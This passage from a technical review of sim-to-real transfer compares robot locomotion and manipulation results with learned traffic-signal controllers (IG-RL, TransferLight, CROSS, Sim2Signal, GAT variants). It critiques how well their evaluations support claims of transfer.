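Policies for handling soft objects transfer worst, according to He and Xu. They describe a 2018 arm policy, trained with randomised images and physics, that succeeded about 90% of the time at the easiest cloth task but only 40% at diagonal folding and 47% at hanging. Other projects did better by transferring something simpler than a full policy. One trained a network to recognise matching points on different pieces of fabric, and averaged 80% success over ten tasks with it. He and Xu conclude that changing what was transferred helped more than widening the randomisation. They judge the transfer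 of touch sensing to be roughly as advanced as the transfer of vision was in 2018.

Policies with near-perfect scores in simulation have also failed in the real world. He and Xu cite a navigation policy, trained on 2.5 billion images, that almost always reached its goal in simulated buildings but did not work in real ones. They say progress then came from real data collected with many robots. Truong and colleagues' later success with Spot shows that a simulator could also be enough if it simulates the right things.

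Real data has kept an advantage in other tasks, both over SplatSim's copies of real scenes and in the mixed training of *DEXTERA*.

| System | What the simulator contained | Real data used in training | Real tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal, Lee and colleagues | Rigid hills, steps and stairs | None for the walking policy | Four one-hour missions | No failures |
| Humanoid G1, WM-LOCO | Stones, stairs, gaps and beams | None | 40 crossings | 37 succeeded |
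| Swift, Kaufmann and colleagues | Flight, battery and motor control | Motion-capture flights, with about 50 seconds for the final correction | 25 races against champions | 15 won |
| Humanoid G1, *HUMANO* | Four handling tasks | None for these tasks | 40 trials | 45% |
| Robot hands, *DexFormer 2.0* | Grasping | None | 25 trials per hand | 23 and 17 succeeded |
| Robot hands, *DEXTERA*, best policy | Six task and robot combinations | None, or some demonstrations | Same six combinations | 36.7%, or 67.5% with real data |
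| OpenAI's hand | Hand and Rubik's cube | Measurements of the hand and cube | 10 attempts, with sensors in the cube | 2 full scrambles |
| Two arms, Jin and colleagues, best policy | Five tabletop tasks | None for these tasks | 1,560 trials | 42.8% |

He and Xu's review supports the general pattern but also shows how little it has been checked. They graded the main claim in each of 43 papers on sim-to-real transfer. In 34, the researchers made a comparison that isolated the effect of the transfer method, but only three of those papers also reported how much the results varied. Among 185 claims about robot transfer of all kinds, He and Xu found none that an independent group had replicated. The papers were not a random sample, and one person did most of the grading.

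### Why walking transferred before handling objects

Both walking and grasping depend on contact, which simulators model crudely. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that the usual simplifications can produce false forces and unstable grasps. A walking robot can tolerate much of this error because its feet only need enough support to keep the body up. A hand has to balance the forces from several fingers on a small object, and a slight error in friction or shape can make the object turn or slip. A drone avoids the problem because it touches nothing in flight.

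Contact cannot be the whole explanation. Sensing also matters, since poor graphics did more harm than drastic physics errors in Jin and colleagues' tests. A walking policy can work well with joint and motion sensors alone, and Lee and colleagues' policy used no vision. Handling an object usually requires the robot to see it, often while its own hand blocks the view. Touch sensors could supply what the camera misses, but OpenAI left them out because they are difficult to simulate.

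Mistakes are also easier to correct while walking than while handling objects. If a foot lands badly, the next step can restore balance a fraction of a second later. An object that falls off the table is out of reach, and one that tips over may need a different grasp.

A walking policy also controls one body, which engineers can weigh and measure before training. The ground varies, but a policy can often treat it as a surface with some height, slope and friction. A household robot must handle objects of every shape, weight and softness, and a policy that grips a bottle well may not be able to use a hammer.

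### What the successful cases have in common

The successful transfers share five conditions. They are a pattern across projects, and the trials do not show how much each condition contributes.

Engineers understood the physics of legged robots and drones well enough to write it as equations or measure it. These robots consist mostly of rigid parts and motors, and Swift's simulator predicted individual motor commands to within 1%. Where the equations were not accurate enough, engineers added learned motor models for ANYmal and error models for Swift, which needed only a few minutes of recordings or less.

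The goal was also nearly the same in simulation and reality. A fall is a failure in both, and so is a drone missing a gate. Swift's reward combined progress towards the next gate with keeping that gate in view, and penalised crashes. But it did not account for opponents, and four of Swift's ten defeats came from collisions with them.

Fast feedback let the policies correct errors before they grew. The A1's walking policy chose a new action a hundred times a second. Aljalbout and colleagues report that fast low-level controllers also improve transfer for robot arms by steadying them against disturbances. Moving slowly can also help, because delays and errors in the simulated forces then have less effect between corrections.

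Researchers could easily repeat trials on the real machine as well as in simulation. Kaufmann and colleagues recorded 483 laps by Swift on the real track in one week. Researchers could reset a robot, run the same test again and look for the cause of a failure. This makes gradual improvement possible but doesn't guarantee quick success. OpenAI spent months adjusting ranges and retesting.

The robotics researchers could tolerate failures. Xu and Tran's first controller broke the wheels of a laboratory cart, and they trained another controller. Swift lost eight races because it collided with gates or opponents. Even robotics teams limited the risks they took, and Kumar and colleagues decided not to run one policy on the A1.

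## Traffic-signal controllers trained on synthetic road networks

Most transfer experiments with learned signal controllers take place in a simulator, because an untested controller could jam a city's streets. They test whether a policy trained on some road networks also works on others, as in Devailly and colleagues' Manhattan experiment.

### Why one network per junction does not transfer

A signal controller decides which phase gets a green light and when to switch to another. The junction's layout determines what the controller observes and which phases it can choose. A T-junction may have six incoming lanes and three phases, while a large crossroads has more of each. An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so a network trained at the T-junction cannot be used unchanged at the crossroads.

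Engineers can add blank inputs and outputs so that the sizes match across junctions, but the same output can still mean different things at different junctions. Braun (2026) points out in *A Graph-Based Control Interface for Traffic Signals on Heterogeneous Road Networks* that "phase 2" might be the left turns from the north at one junction and the straight-ahead traffic from the east at another.

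Many researchers have trained a separate network for each junction instead. The amount of training grows with every signal, and any change to the roads requires retraining. Training is also unstable because neighbouring controllers learn at the same time, which keeps changing the traffic each one receives. A single controller for the whole city would avoid this instability but would have far too many choices. If each of Manhattan's 3,971 signals can either hold its phase or switch, the number of possible joint decisions has 1,196 digits.

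### A graph of vehicles, lanes, connections and signals

IG-RL, short for inductive graph reinforcement learning, uses one small network at every junction. It represents the traffic as a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by links. The graph has four types of node:

- A **vehicle** node holds the vehicle's speed and its position on the lane.
- A **lane** node holds the lane's length. In a simpler version without vehicle nodes, it also holds the number of vehicles on the lane and their average speed.
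- A **connection** node stands for a permitted route from one lane to another across the junction. It records whether the route has a green light, whether it has priority, and how many phase changes remain until it next opens.
- A **signal** node holds the time since the last change of phase.

Links follow the physical layout. Each vehicle node is linked to its lane, each lane to the connections that start or end there, and each connection to the signal that controls it. When a vehicle changes lanes, its link moves to the new lane.

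The network then passes information along the links in rounds. In each round, every node updates its list of numbers from those of its neighbours:

nᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = f(Σᵣ Σⱼ Wᵣ⁽ˡ⁾ · nⱼ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

Here nᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the list for node i after round l, r is a type of link, j runs over the nodes joined to i by links of that type, and f is a simple non-linear function. Each node also has a link to itself, so it keeps its own information. Wᵣ⁽ˡ⁾ is a table of weights shared by all links of type r, so the calculation is the same for lanes in different towns.

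Information about vehicles takes three rounds to reach the signal, passing through the lane and then the connection. The version without vehicle nodes needs two rounds, and each signal receives information only about the lanes that enter and leave its own junction, so it has no direct way to coordinate with its neighbours.

A final layer converts the signal's list of 32 numbers into two estimates of expected return, Q(s, hold) and Q(s, switch), and the controller takes the action with the higher one. Training moves the estimate for the chosen action a towards

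r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ runs over the actions available there. As described earlier, the controller chooses once a second, and the reward is minus the number of vehicles stopped near the junction.

The controller cannot always do what the policy chooses. A yellow light lasts exactly five seconds, and every other phase must last at least five. If the policy selects an earlier switch, the simulator ignores it. Devailly and colleagues therefore trained the network on what the light did rather than what the policy had selected. Without this correction, trips took longer and congestion grew faster.

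### Why the same weights fit any junction

A much simplified controller with one number per node, and weights made up for illustration, shows how this works. Suppose each connection computes

c = max(0, q − 20g)

where q is the number of vehicles on its incoming lane and g is 1 if the connection has a green light and 0 if it has a red one. With fewer than 20 vehicles on the lane, c is zero on green and equals the number of vehicles on red. The signal adds up the values from all its connections and switches if

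0.5 · Σc − 2 > 0

In an example with two crossing one-way streets, the main road has a green light and six vehicles, and the side road has a red light and three. The roads' values are 0 and 3, the score is −0.5, and the signal holds its phase. When four more vehicles arrive on the side road, the sum of the values rises to 7, the score becomes 1.5, and the signal switches.

A larger junction might have eight connections, three of them on red with 4, 2 and 1 vehicles waiting. The total is again 7, so the score is 1.5 and this signal switches too. The calculation can use the same weights at both junctions because a sum can have any number of terms. A separate network for each junction would need two inputs at the first and eight at the second.

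The same weights can be used at any junction, but they may not work well at all of them. A junction with twenty red connections and one car on each has a total of 20, and a threshold that suits a small junction may make this one switch too often. Averaging the values instead of adding them would keep the result from growing with the size of the junction, but early experiments by Devailly and colleagues suggested that such scaling made IG-RL perform worse. The policy therefore has to learn to handle differences in size by training on varied junctions.

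### Training on random networks

Devailly and colleagues used SUMO to generate random road networks, typically with two to six junctions. Roads were 100 to 200 metres long and had one to four lanes. SUMO also generated a fixed cycle for each signal, with 5.5 phases on average. A vehicle entered the network every four seconds on average, and its trip could start and end anywhere. Every two minutes, the program changed the probabilities of the routes, so the policy could not rely on a steady pattern of traffic.

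Thirty simulations ran in parallel, each for 30,000 simulated seconds, which gave about 250 hours of traffic. That is far less than the 13,000 years of simulated experience used to train OpenAI's Rubik's cube policy. The signal policy has only two actions, and one set of weights is trained on data from every junction at once.

### Specialists and generalists

To find out whether varied training helps, Devailly and colleagues compared a specialist policy, trained only on the test network, with a generalist policy, trained on a set of other random networks. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds, and each test lasted until all the trips from one hour of traffic had finished.

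At the traffic rate used in training, the generalist did about as well as the specialist, even though it had not trained on this network. At twice that rate, the generalist did better. Both controllers in this comparison lacked vehicle nodes. A generalist with vehicle nodes was the best controller at both rates, but the paper includes no specialist with vehicle nodes.

Devailly and colleagues attribute a policy's ability to handle unfamiliar levels of traffic to training on varied road networks. The experiment does not fully separate the effect of varied networks from that of varied traffic, because changing the network also changes how busy it is. At one vehicle every four seconds, a network with two junctions is much busier than one with six. The generalist may therefore have trained in denser traffic than the specialist, which could explain its advantage.

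Using a separate network for each junction gave the worst results, behind even signals with fixed timings. These networks had done far better during training, matching a simple rule that changes phase whenever more vehicles are stopped than moving on the incoming lanes. Devailly and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting and the instability of training many controllers at once. In normal traffic, the networks delayed some trips by up to 1,000 seconds, while the generalist with vehicle nodes delayed none by more than 100.

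### The Manhattan test

Devailly and colleagues then ran the generalist on a map of Manhattan with 3,971 signals and 55,641 lanes. They used the version without vehicle nodes because the computation it needs does not grow with the number of cars. It had 11,076 parameters and ran on one graphics processor. They tested each method on five randomly generated hours of traffic.

The score was the total delay at each moment:

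d = Σᵥ (s*ᵥ − sᵥ)/s*ᵥ

where sᵥ is the speed of vehicle v and s*ᵥ is the highest speed it could legally reach on its lane. A stationary car adds 1 to the total and a car at half speed adds 0.5. Under IG-RL, the delay grew more slowly and levelled off lower than under either of the other methods, which were fixed timings and the simple rule based on stopped and moving vehicles.

Devailly and colleagues compared the policy with only two simple methods, because training a network for each of the 3,971 junctions would have taken too much time and memory, and training a specialist on the whole of Manhattan would have taken too long in simulation. The test therefore shows that the policy still beat both methods, but not how much performance it lost by training elsewhere. The researchers also did not compare individual trips, since many had not finished when the hour ended.

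Only the street map was real. The trips were random, and SUMO generated both the signal cycles and the cars' movements. Devailly and colleagues' follow-up paper, *Model-based graph reinforcement learning for inductive traffic signal control* (2022), confirms in a footnote that the map came from OpenStreetMap and that the traffic in its own Manhattan test was not based on observations of the city.

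Traffic was also very light. One vehicle entered per second across all of Manhattan, or 3,600 an hour, which is less than one an hour per signal. In training, 900 vehicles an hour entered networks with two to six junctions, or 150 to 450 per signal. Trips across Manhattan may pass many more junctions than trips on a small network, which would narrow the difference. But even if every car passed 50 signals, the average signal would handle about 45 cars an hour. The random trips were unevenly spread, so traffic was heavier in some areas.

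With so few cars, fixed timings are easy to improve on because they keep drivers waiting at red lights when nothing is crossing. The lack of coordination between signals would matter most when queues stretch back from one junction to the next, which is also less likely in light traffic.

### Manhattan in heavy traffic

The follow-up tested IG-RL on the same map under much heavier traffic. The signals ran on fixed timings for the first 30 minutes, while about 18,000 vehicles entered, or ten per second. Each method then controlled the signals for an hour as the streets continued to fill. The follow-up reports 30 such tests.

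IG-RL still did better than fixed timings over the hour, but after a while it seemed to fall behind the simple rule it had beaten in light traffic. Devailly and colleagues suspect that the traffic had become denser than any in the policy's training. If so, the heavier traffic was a bigger problem than the unfamiliar streets.

The new method, MuJAM, beat both IG-RL and the simple rule. It learns to predict how traffic will respond to the signals and to coordinate the signals at different junctions. Like IG-RL, MuJAM had trained only on small random networks, so transfer to heavy traffic was possible, but the results showed that success in light traffic was not enough to predict it.

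### What changed between training and testing

The return of a signal policy depends on at least the road map, the demand (when and where people travel), and the behaviour of drivers, detectors and signal equipment. Devailly and colleagues trained on random road maps and demand. Their Manhattan test used a new map and new demand, but drivers, detectors and signal equipment still behaved as they did in SUMO.

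The robotics experiments they cite did the reverse, keeping the task much the same but changing the equivalent of ξ by moving to a physical machine. Sadeghi and colleagues' best controller also trained on some real images.

As Devailly and colleagues rightly note, both approaches train a policy on many random variants and then apply it to one it has not seen. But the Manhattan test measured transfer between road layouts inside one simulator. The nearest equivalent in robotics would be to train a simulated hand on blocks of many shapes and then test it on an unfamiliar shape in the same simulator. Success would be useful evidence that the policy can handle new shapes, but it could still fail on a real hand.

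### TransferLight

Schmidt, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *TransferLight*, made the link with robotics explicit by describing their training as domain randomisation. Their policy trains on random road networks, much as IG-RL does, and also on random patterns of departure. For each route, the program draws the departure times from

t = t_max · b, with b drawn from Beta(α, β)

where t_max is the length of the simulation. The beta distribution produces values between 0 and 1, and its two parameters determine whether most cars leave early, late or around the middle. The program picks both parameters at random between 1 and 10, so training includes traffic peaks at different times. This adds variety to m and d but leaves ξ alone. Every vehicle in training was an ordinary passenger car, and SUMO ran both the training and the tests.

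TransferLight can choose any phase instead of following a fixed cycle. It divides each lane into 10-metre segments and combines their traffic densities into a description of each movement through the junction. It then combines these descriptions into one for each phase and scores the phases.

Schmidt and colleagues tested the controller trained on synthetic networks on published traffic scenarios for German cities, with no further training. On a Cologne network with eight signalled junctions, it beat every other method they tried, including a learned controller that had been trained on that network. The win over the learned controller is weaker evidence, because that controller failed at some junctions and caused jams early in the test.

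They also removed parts of the controller's neural network one at a time. With the full version, vehicles on the Cologne road network had an average travel time of 92 seconds. The average rose to 145 seconds without the information about which movements each phase allows, forbids or gives priority to. Removing any of the other three parts added about a second or less. A policy for unfamiliar junctions evidently needs an accurate description of what each phase does.

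TransferLight failed on a network of 21 junctions in Ingolstadt. After about 20 minutes, it began to choose poor phase sequences. A jam then formed around a few junctions and spread across the network before the policy could clear it. Schmidt and colleagues did not find the cause. The Ingolstadt traffic included buses, which were absent from training, but the researchers did not test whether this contributed to the failure.

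### Later controllers and recorded traffic

The clearest test with recorded traffic comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CROSS*. They trained their controller, CROSS, on three synthetic networks and ran it unchanged on networks from the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou, using traffic-flow data collected there. They compared it with GESA and Unicorn, two learned controllers trained on the same synthetic networks, and with max-pressure control, a rule that needs no training. For each movement, max-pressure subtracts the queue on the road ahead from the queue waiting at the light. It then gives green to the phase whose movements have the largest total.

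| Average delay, in seconds | 5×5 grid, used in training | Jinan, first dataset | Hangzhou, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 404 | 170 | 200 |
| Max-pressure | 570 | 26 | 21 |
| GESA | 1,012 | 77 | 60 |
| Unicorn | 183 | 313 | 197 |
| CROSS | 152 | 53 | 56 |

CROSS had by far the lowest delay on the hardest synthetic network, but max-pressure beat all the learned controllers on all five Chinese datasets. Unicorn came second on the synthetic grid but did worse than fixed timings on the first Jinan dataset. As with OpenAI's block policies, training scores were poor predictors of what would transfer.

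The figures leave out vehicles that had not finished their trips, which can make a controller that causes jams look better than it is. This omission does not explain max-pressure's lead in the first Jinan test, because slightly more trips finished under max-pressure than under CROSS. Chen and colleagues say that training on synthetic data and testing on these datasets mirrors practical sim-to-real deployment. The tests used real traffic demand, but SUMO simulated the vehicles' movements.

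*ProcessLight* (2026) describes a controller built on a language model that was trained on one synthetic dataset and then tested on the same five sets of Jinan and Hangzhou traffic. Both training and testing used CityFlow, a different simulator.

Other work tests different kinds of transfer without making the traffic more realistic. *LATS* (2026) reports that a policy trained on a uniform grid outperformed two other learned controllers on an irregular network based on Monaco. *OracleTSC* (2026) moves a language-model controller from one junction to another, and *BEVLight* (2026) learns from people who watched simulated junctions from above and chose the signal phases.

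Braun found that a policy can transfer to one kind of new road network but not to another. His neural network scores each movement, and ordinary code adds up the scores for each phase. If four movements score 1.2, 0.7, 0.6 and −0.4, a phase that serves the first two gets 1.9 and a phase that serves the last two gets 0.2. The code specifies which phases are legal at each junction, so the neural network does not have to learn them.

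Policies trained on small grids also worked on a larger one. At the heaviest demand, 82% of trips finished within the simulation under the learned policy, compared with 72% under max-pressure, although the learned policy could act every five seconds and max-pressure only every ten. When Braun removed half or more of the signals, a policy trained with signals at every junction still ran without error, but it made worse decisions and fell behind max-pressure.

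Braun also trained one policy on simulations of four German cities and tested it on a fifth, Stuttgart. About 51% of trips finished there, compared with 44% under fixed timings, but vehicles spent more time waiting. The result comes from a single training run and three samples of traffic. Across all the cities, the policy did better when it chose phases partly at random than when it always chose the highest-scoring one, which is a drawback for controlling real traffic signals.

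Unlike these experiments, *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (Zhu and Tan, 2026) measures how much worse a policy performs when it is trained on another city's roads. Zhu and Tan trained one policy on a map of Qinzhou, China, and tested it on a map of Lianyungang, another Chinese city, where they also trained a second policy for comparison. The average delay was 167.4 seconds with the transferred policy and 163.4 seconds with the local one, a difference of 2.4%. Both maps were real, but a random process generated the vehicle arrivals in Lianyungang.

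The policy only sets the balance between two max-pressure rules, so a poor choice could do little harm. One rule uses queues at detectors, and the other uses the travel times of cars that report their positions. Used alone, the rules gave average delays of 191.9 and 172.2 seconds, respectively. Zhu and Tan also prove that, under the assumptions of their traffic model, queues stay bounded whatever balance the policy sets, as long as some controller could handle the demand. *SelectLight* (2026) restricts learning in a similar way. An optimisation program generates several workable signal plans, and the learned part picks one.

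These designs limit the damage a poor decision can do on an unfamiliar network. A policy that chooses phases directly could in principle perform better, but the Jinan and Hangzhou results suggest it may also perform worse than the simple rule it was meant to replace.

### Varied layouts and varied physics

Training on many road networks prepares a policy for different problems from training on many versions of the physics.

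| What may differ at the new site | Training on varied layouts | Training on varied physics |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lanes, roads and phases | Prepares the policy | Does not help |
| Length of roads and distance between junctions | Prepares the policy within the training range | Does not help |
| Amount and timing of traffic | Helps only if training also varies the trips | Helps only if training also varies the trips |
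| How drivers accelerate, follow and react | Does not help | Prepares the policy if the simulator has a setting for it |
| Faulty detectors and slow signal equipment | Does not help | Prepares the policy if researchers add them |
| Effects missing from the simulator | Does not help | Sometimes helps, as with the packet of crisps under Peng and colleagues' puck |

The two also differ in what the policy has to infer. A city has a map of its roads, and IG-RL receives the relevant part as input, so the policy does not need to infer details such as the number of lanes at a junction, only to use them well. A city could even train a specialist on its own map, as Zhu and Tan did for Lianyungang. With a generalist, it does not have to do this or retrain whenever a road changes.

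A map does not show how drivers behave. If drivers in one city pull away from a green light more slowly than in another, a policy has to infer this from how the queues respond and then adjust its timing. IG-RL acts on the current traffic state, and its only information about the past is the time since the last phase change. Even if Devailly and colleagues had trained it with many kinds of driver, it would probably have learned a compromise timing, like the memoryless policy in the earlier example with a motor of unknown strength.

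Researchers could vary m, d and ξ together. A policy with memory could then use the map it receives and estimate ξ from what happens at each junction. Setting realistic ranges for ξ would require measuring how real drivers, detectors and signals behave.

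## Where simulated traffic differs from real traffic

On a real street, detectors break, signals change late, and drivers slow down in the rain. Traffic simulators usually leave these out, and training rewards omit some of a road agency's aims, such as safety. Al Rafi and colleagues built their September 2026 benchmark, Sim2Signal, to measure how much each difference harms a learned controller and which remedies help.

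### How Sim2Signal works

Every policy trains in CityFlow, and SUMO represents the real street. Both simulators use the same roads, traffic demand and signal settings. The researchers adjusted the simulated vehicles until a policy's average travel times in the two simulators differed by 0.3 to 19 seconds. They then introduced a fault or other change into SUMO, so any large further drop in performance came mainly from that change.

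The ten road networks come from Tempe and Bullhead City in the United States, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. Each place has one single-junction network and one larger network, with up to 16 signals. Al Rafi and colleagues compared direct transfer with 18 remedies across 33 settings. Their two base controllers were DQN, which estimates the expected return of each phase, and PressLight, which learns to reduce the difference in queues that max-pressure control uses.

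Every remedy started from the same trained policy and had up to 300 more one-hour episodes, of which at most 100 could run in SUMO. On a real street, those 100 episodes would be 100 hours of traffic controlled by a policy that was still learning. Except in the reward tests, each remedy's score is the average of its five best evaluations, while direct transfer had only one evaluation. This scoring favours the remedies, and a city could not try dozens of versions of a controller and count only the best five.

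Each result also comes from a single random seed, so a small difference between two methods on one network may be due to chance. The benchmark includes no pedestrians.

### Detectors that fail or have a short range

Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which a quarter reported no data and the rest missed an average of 29% of their measurements. Working detectors also have a limited range. Wire loops in the road cover from a few metres to about 35, and video systems reach about 60 metres.

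The benchmark simulates three kinds of fault: random errors in the readings, failed detectors, and hidden vehicles beyond 10, 20, 50 or 100 metres from the stop line. Four further settings combine all three. A failed detector reports zero for the whole hour, just as it would for an empty lane, so a policy may keep a queue of cars waiting at a red light.

Short observation range caused the largest median increase in travel time. At the Bullhead City junction, the DQN policy's average travel time was 118 seconds in CityFlow. It rose to 2,333 seconds in SUMO when the policy could observe only the last 100 metres of each lane, which is more than most real detectors cover, and only 81 vehicles finished their trips in the hour.

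A method called reconstruction trains a network to estimate the correct readings from faulty ones and passes the estimates to the policy. It brought the average back down to 127 seconds, with 1,373 vehicles finishing, and had the lowest median gap of any remedy for detector faults. Four other methods, which convert the readings into a summary meant to stay the same with or without a fault, recovered less.

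No remedy was reliable on every network. Under random errors with a standard deviation of 10, domain randomisation cut the average travel time from 1,448 seconds to 135 at the Bullhead City junction but raised it from 43 seconds to 85 at the Ingolstadt junction. In 18 of the 40 tests of DQN with failed detectors, none of the six remedies did better than direct transfer.

The tests of failed detectors also show the weakness of using one random seed. At four of the five single junctions, the DQN policy scored the same with failure rates of 5% and 20%, probably because the same detectors failed both times. On the three-signal Cologne network, its average was 144 seconds at 5% and 82 seconds at 20%. The results evidently depend on which detectors fail, and a single draw cannot average out that effect.

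### Signals that change late

Some real signals show a countdown before a new phase begins. In the benchmark, the policy makes a request every 10 seconds and SUMO carries it out 20, 30, 40 or 60 seconds later, so two to six requests are waiting at any time. This delay caused a larger median loss in performance than any other type of change.

Suppose each request takes effect after 20 seconds, and ten cars are waiting on a side road and six on the main road. Two pending requests will both give the side road a green light, so during those 20 seconds all ten cars leave it, while four more join the main road. A policy that uses the current queues requests green for the side road again, and that request takes effect when the road is empty. If the policy could predict the queues 20 seconds ahead, it would choose the main road.

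Delayed-Q, one of the most successful remedies, makes this kind of prediction. It trains a forward model f to predict the next state and applies it to each of the k waiting requests in turn:

ŝ = f(… f(f(sₜ, aₜ₋ₖ), aₜ₋ₖ₊₁) …, aₜ₋₁)  and  aₜ = argmax Q(ŝ, a)

Here ŝ is the state predicted for the moment the new request takes effect, and Q estimates the return from each possible phase. PRLight, the other successful method, predicts the later traffic in one step. Both methods removed most of the harm, even though they assumed a 20-second delay and the actual delay was as long as 60 seconds.

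A third method trained under the delay but still chose phases from the current observation, and it recovered much less, so training under the delay was not enough. By contrast, Tan and colleagues got good results on the Minitaur robot by training with delayed observations, but those delays lasted only milliseconds.

### Phase changes that the rules forbid

Simulators often let a policy switch from any phase to any other. Real signal programs set minimum and maximum green times, and many also restrict the order of phases. Al Rafi and colleagues tested these rules on their four networks from Tempe and Bullhead City because they had real signal plans for both cities. Their strictest setting allowed only one successor to each phase, and three others disabled about 43% of possible changes. If a policy requested a forbidden change, the signal kept its current phase.

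These restrictions did less harm than most other changes, and the remedies recovered much of the loss. One remedy, action shielding, removes forbidden phases from the policy's options. If a policy scores three phases 5, 4 and 2 and the rules forbid the first, a shielded controller picks the second. Without the shield, it would request the first and the signal would not change.

Domain randomisation combined with a shield worked best. Each training episode used a new random set of rules that disabled 20–45% of the allowed changes. The policy learned to cope with restrictions in general, and the shield then supplied the junction's exact rules. A city already has these rules in its signal plans, so it does not need to estimate them from traffic data.

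### Drivers, loads and weather

For the transition gap, Al Rafi and colleagues changed how SUMO's vehicles accelerate, brake and follow one another. Under normal conditions, the vehicles accelerate at 2.6 metres per second squared, so a car starting from rest covers 20 metres in 3.9 seconds. In simulated snow, they accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared and take 8.9 seconds to cover the same distance, after a half-second delay before moving, so fewer cars get through each green light.

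The table gives average travel times at the single Tempe junction, where the DQN policy averaged 143 seconds in CityFlow.

| Condition | Acceleration, in m/s² | DQN, direct transfer | Fixed timings | Max-pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light loads | 1.0 | 159 s | 206 s | 262 s |
| Heavy loads | 1.0 | 159 s | 207 s | 264 s |
| Rain | 0.75 | 167 s | 210 s | 274 s |
| Snow | 0.5 | 1,179 s | 221 s | 307 s |

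The learned policy was the best of the three until it snowed, and then it was by far the worst. Estimating the new driving parameters, as BayesSim does for robots, cut its average in snow to about 214 seconds, which was only slightly better than fixed timings that needed no data.

Across all ten networks, four of the five remedies for changed driving recovered about the same amount. Of these four, domain randomisation used no episodes in SUMO and the other three used 100 each. The fifth remedy, ordinary grounded action transformation (GAT), recovered almost nothing.

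GAT replaces the policy's action in the simulator with one that should produce the result expected in reality. This may work less well for traffic signals than for robots. In the earlier example of a trolley that was too light in simulation, GAT could halve the force. But a signal has only a few phases to choose from, and there may be none that makes simulated traffic move as slowly as real traffic in snow.

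### Versions of GAT for traffic signals

GAT also depends on a forward model, which may predict badly in conditions that the real data hardly cover. *Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control* (2023) introduced UGAT to address this. UGAT estimates the uncertainty of each prediction and keeps the policy's original action when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which changes during training. In the snow test at the Tempe junction, UGAT reduced the DQN policy's average to about 238 seconds, while ordinary GAT reduced it to about 247.

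*Prompt to Transfer* (Da, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tries to supply the missing information with a language model. Its method, PromptGAT, prompts GPT-4 with the weather, the road type and the number of vehicles on a lane to estimate the vehicles' acceleration, braking, emergency braking and delay in starting. The forward model uses these estimates together with the traffic data.

The policies were trained in CityFlow, where the average travel time was 111 seconds, and tested in SUMO under almost the same four conditions as in Sim2Signal. Each result is an average of five runs.

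| Average travel time | Direct transfer | Ordinary GAT | PromptGAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light loads | 159 s | 156 s | 155 s |
| Heavy loads | 177 s | 181 s | 174 s |
| Rain | 206 s | 214 s | 198 s |
| Snow | 332 s | 319 s | 310 s |

PromptGAT had the lowest average in every condition, but the gains were small. In snow it removed 22 of the 221 seconds that transfer had added. It beat ordinary GAT by about 8 seconds, which is less than the standard deviation across runs for either method (12 seconds for GAT and 23 for PromptGAT). GPT-4's estimates followed the same trend as the driving parameters in SUMO. But researchers had chosen those parameters to represent snow and rain, so the agreement does not show that GPT-4 can predict how drivers in a particular city behave.

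### Signals that affect one another

A robot arm in a laboratory usually works alone, but a traffic signal receives cars released by neighbouring signals, so the effect of changing its phase depends partly on what those signals do. Turnau, Da and colleagues (2025) adapted GAT to this situation in *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation*.

A single pair of forward and inverse models can cover the whole network, but the models become hard to train as the number of signals grows. Using a separate pair for each signal ignores neighbouring signals. The new method, JL-GAT, gives each signal its own pair of models and includes the observations and actions of nearby signals in their inputs.

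GAT computes a replacement action for each signal as if neighbouring signals will carry out their original actions. If two neighbours change their actions at once, both replacements are based on a wrong assumption. Turnau and colleagues call this the "cascading invalidation effect", because the error can spread from signal to signal. They tried two solutions. In one, neighbouring signals take turns using GAT during training. In the other, each signal in a network of N signals uses it at random with a probability of 1/N. With three signals, the chance that a given pair of neighbours both use it at the same step is one in nine.

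The table gives average travel times from six trials, with the random version of JL-GAT.

| | CityFlow | Direct transfer | One pair of models | Separate pairs | JL-GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three signals, rain | 121 s | 310 s | 298 s | 277 s | 263 s |
| Three signals, snow | 121 s | 473 s | 473 s | 463 s | 456 s |
| 16 signals, rain | 327 s | 486 s | 486 s | 477 s | 467 s |
| 16 signals, snow | 327 s | 593 s | 593 s | 573 s | 566 s |

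JL-GAT performed best in every case, so information about neighbours evidently helps. It removed about 25% of the gap for three signals in rain, but only 5–12% in the other three cases. These figures may be too high, because Turnau and colleagues selected the best training stage of each trial by its travel time in the "real" environment. Adding UGAT's uncertainty rule to JL-GAT improved the average travel time by another two to three seconds, which was less than the variation between trials.

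### Randomisation and meta-learning at one junction

Domain randomisation looks more promising in a study of a single junction in Lemgo, Germany. In *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*, Müller and Sabatelli (2023) trained policies in SUMO and tested them in VISSIM, a professional traffic simulator with a different model of driver behaviour. The junction's shape also differed between the two simulators. The SUMO version came from OpenStreetMap, which can misplace stop lines, and they built the VISSIM version from satellite images.

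The junction had four streets and four pedestrian crossings, with cars, lorries, buses, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians. Traffic engineers had written a program that checked every request from the policy against the legal rules for changing phase, which the policy could not override.

Müller and Sabatelli compared three ways of training. The baseline used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with fixed simulator settings. The second method added domain randomisation, which drew new values for driving style, vehicle size, traffic volume and detector errors in each episode. Detectors missed up to 6% of vehicles, and traffic volume varied from 85% to 118% of normal.

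The third method, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), looks for a policy that can adapt to a new environment after a few training steps. For each simulated environment i, it takes a trial step from the current weights θ:

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

where Lᵢ measures how badly the policy performs in that environment, ∇Lᵢ is the direction in which Lᵢ rises fastest, and α is the size of the step. MAML then adjusts θ to minimise the sum of Lᵢ(θᵢ′), the losses after the trial steps. This rewards a good starting point for further training, whereas domain randomisation looks for a policy that needs no further training.

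| Average in VISSIM | Queue | Longest vehicle wait on each lane | Pedestrian wait |
|---|---|---|---|
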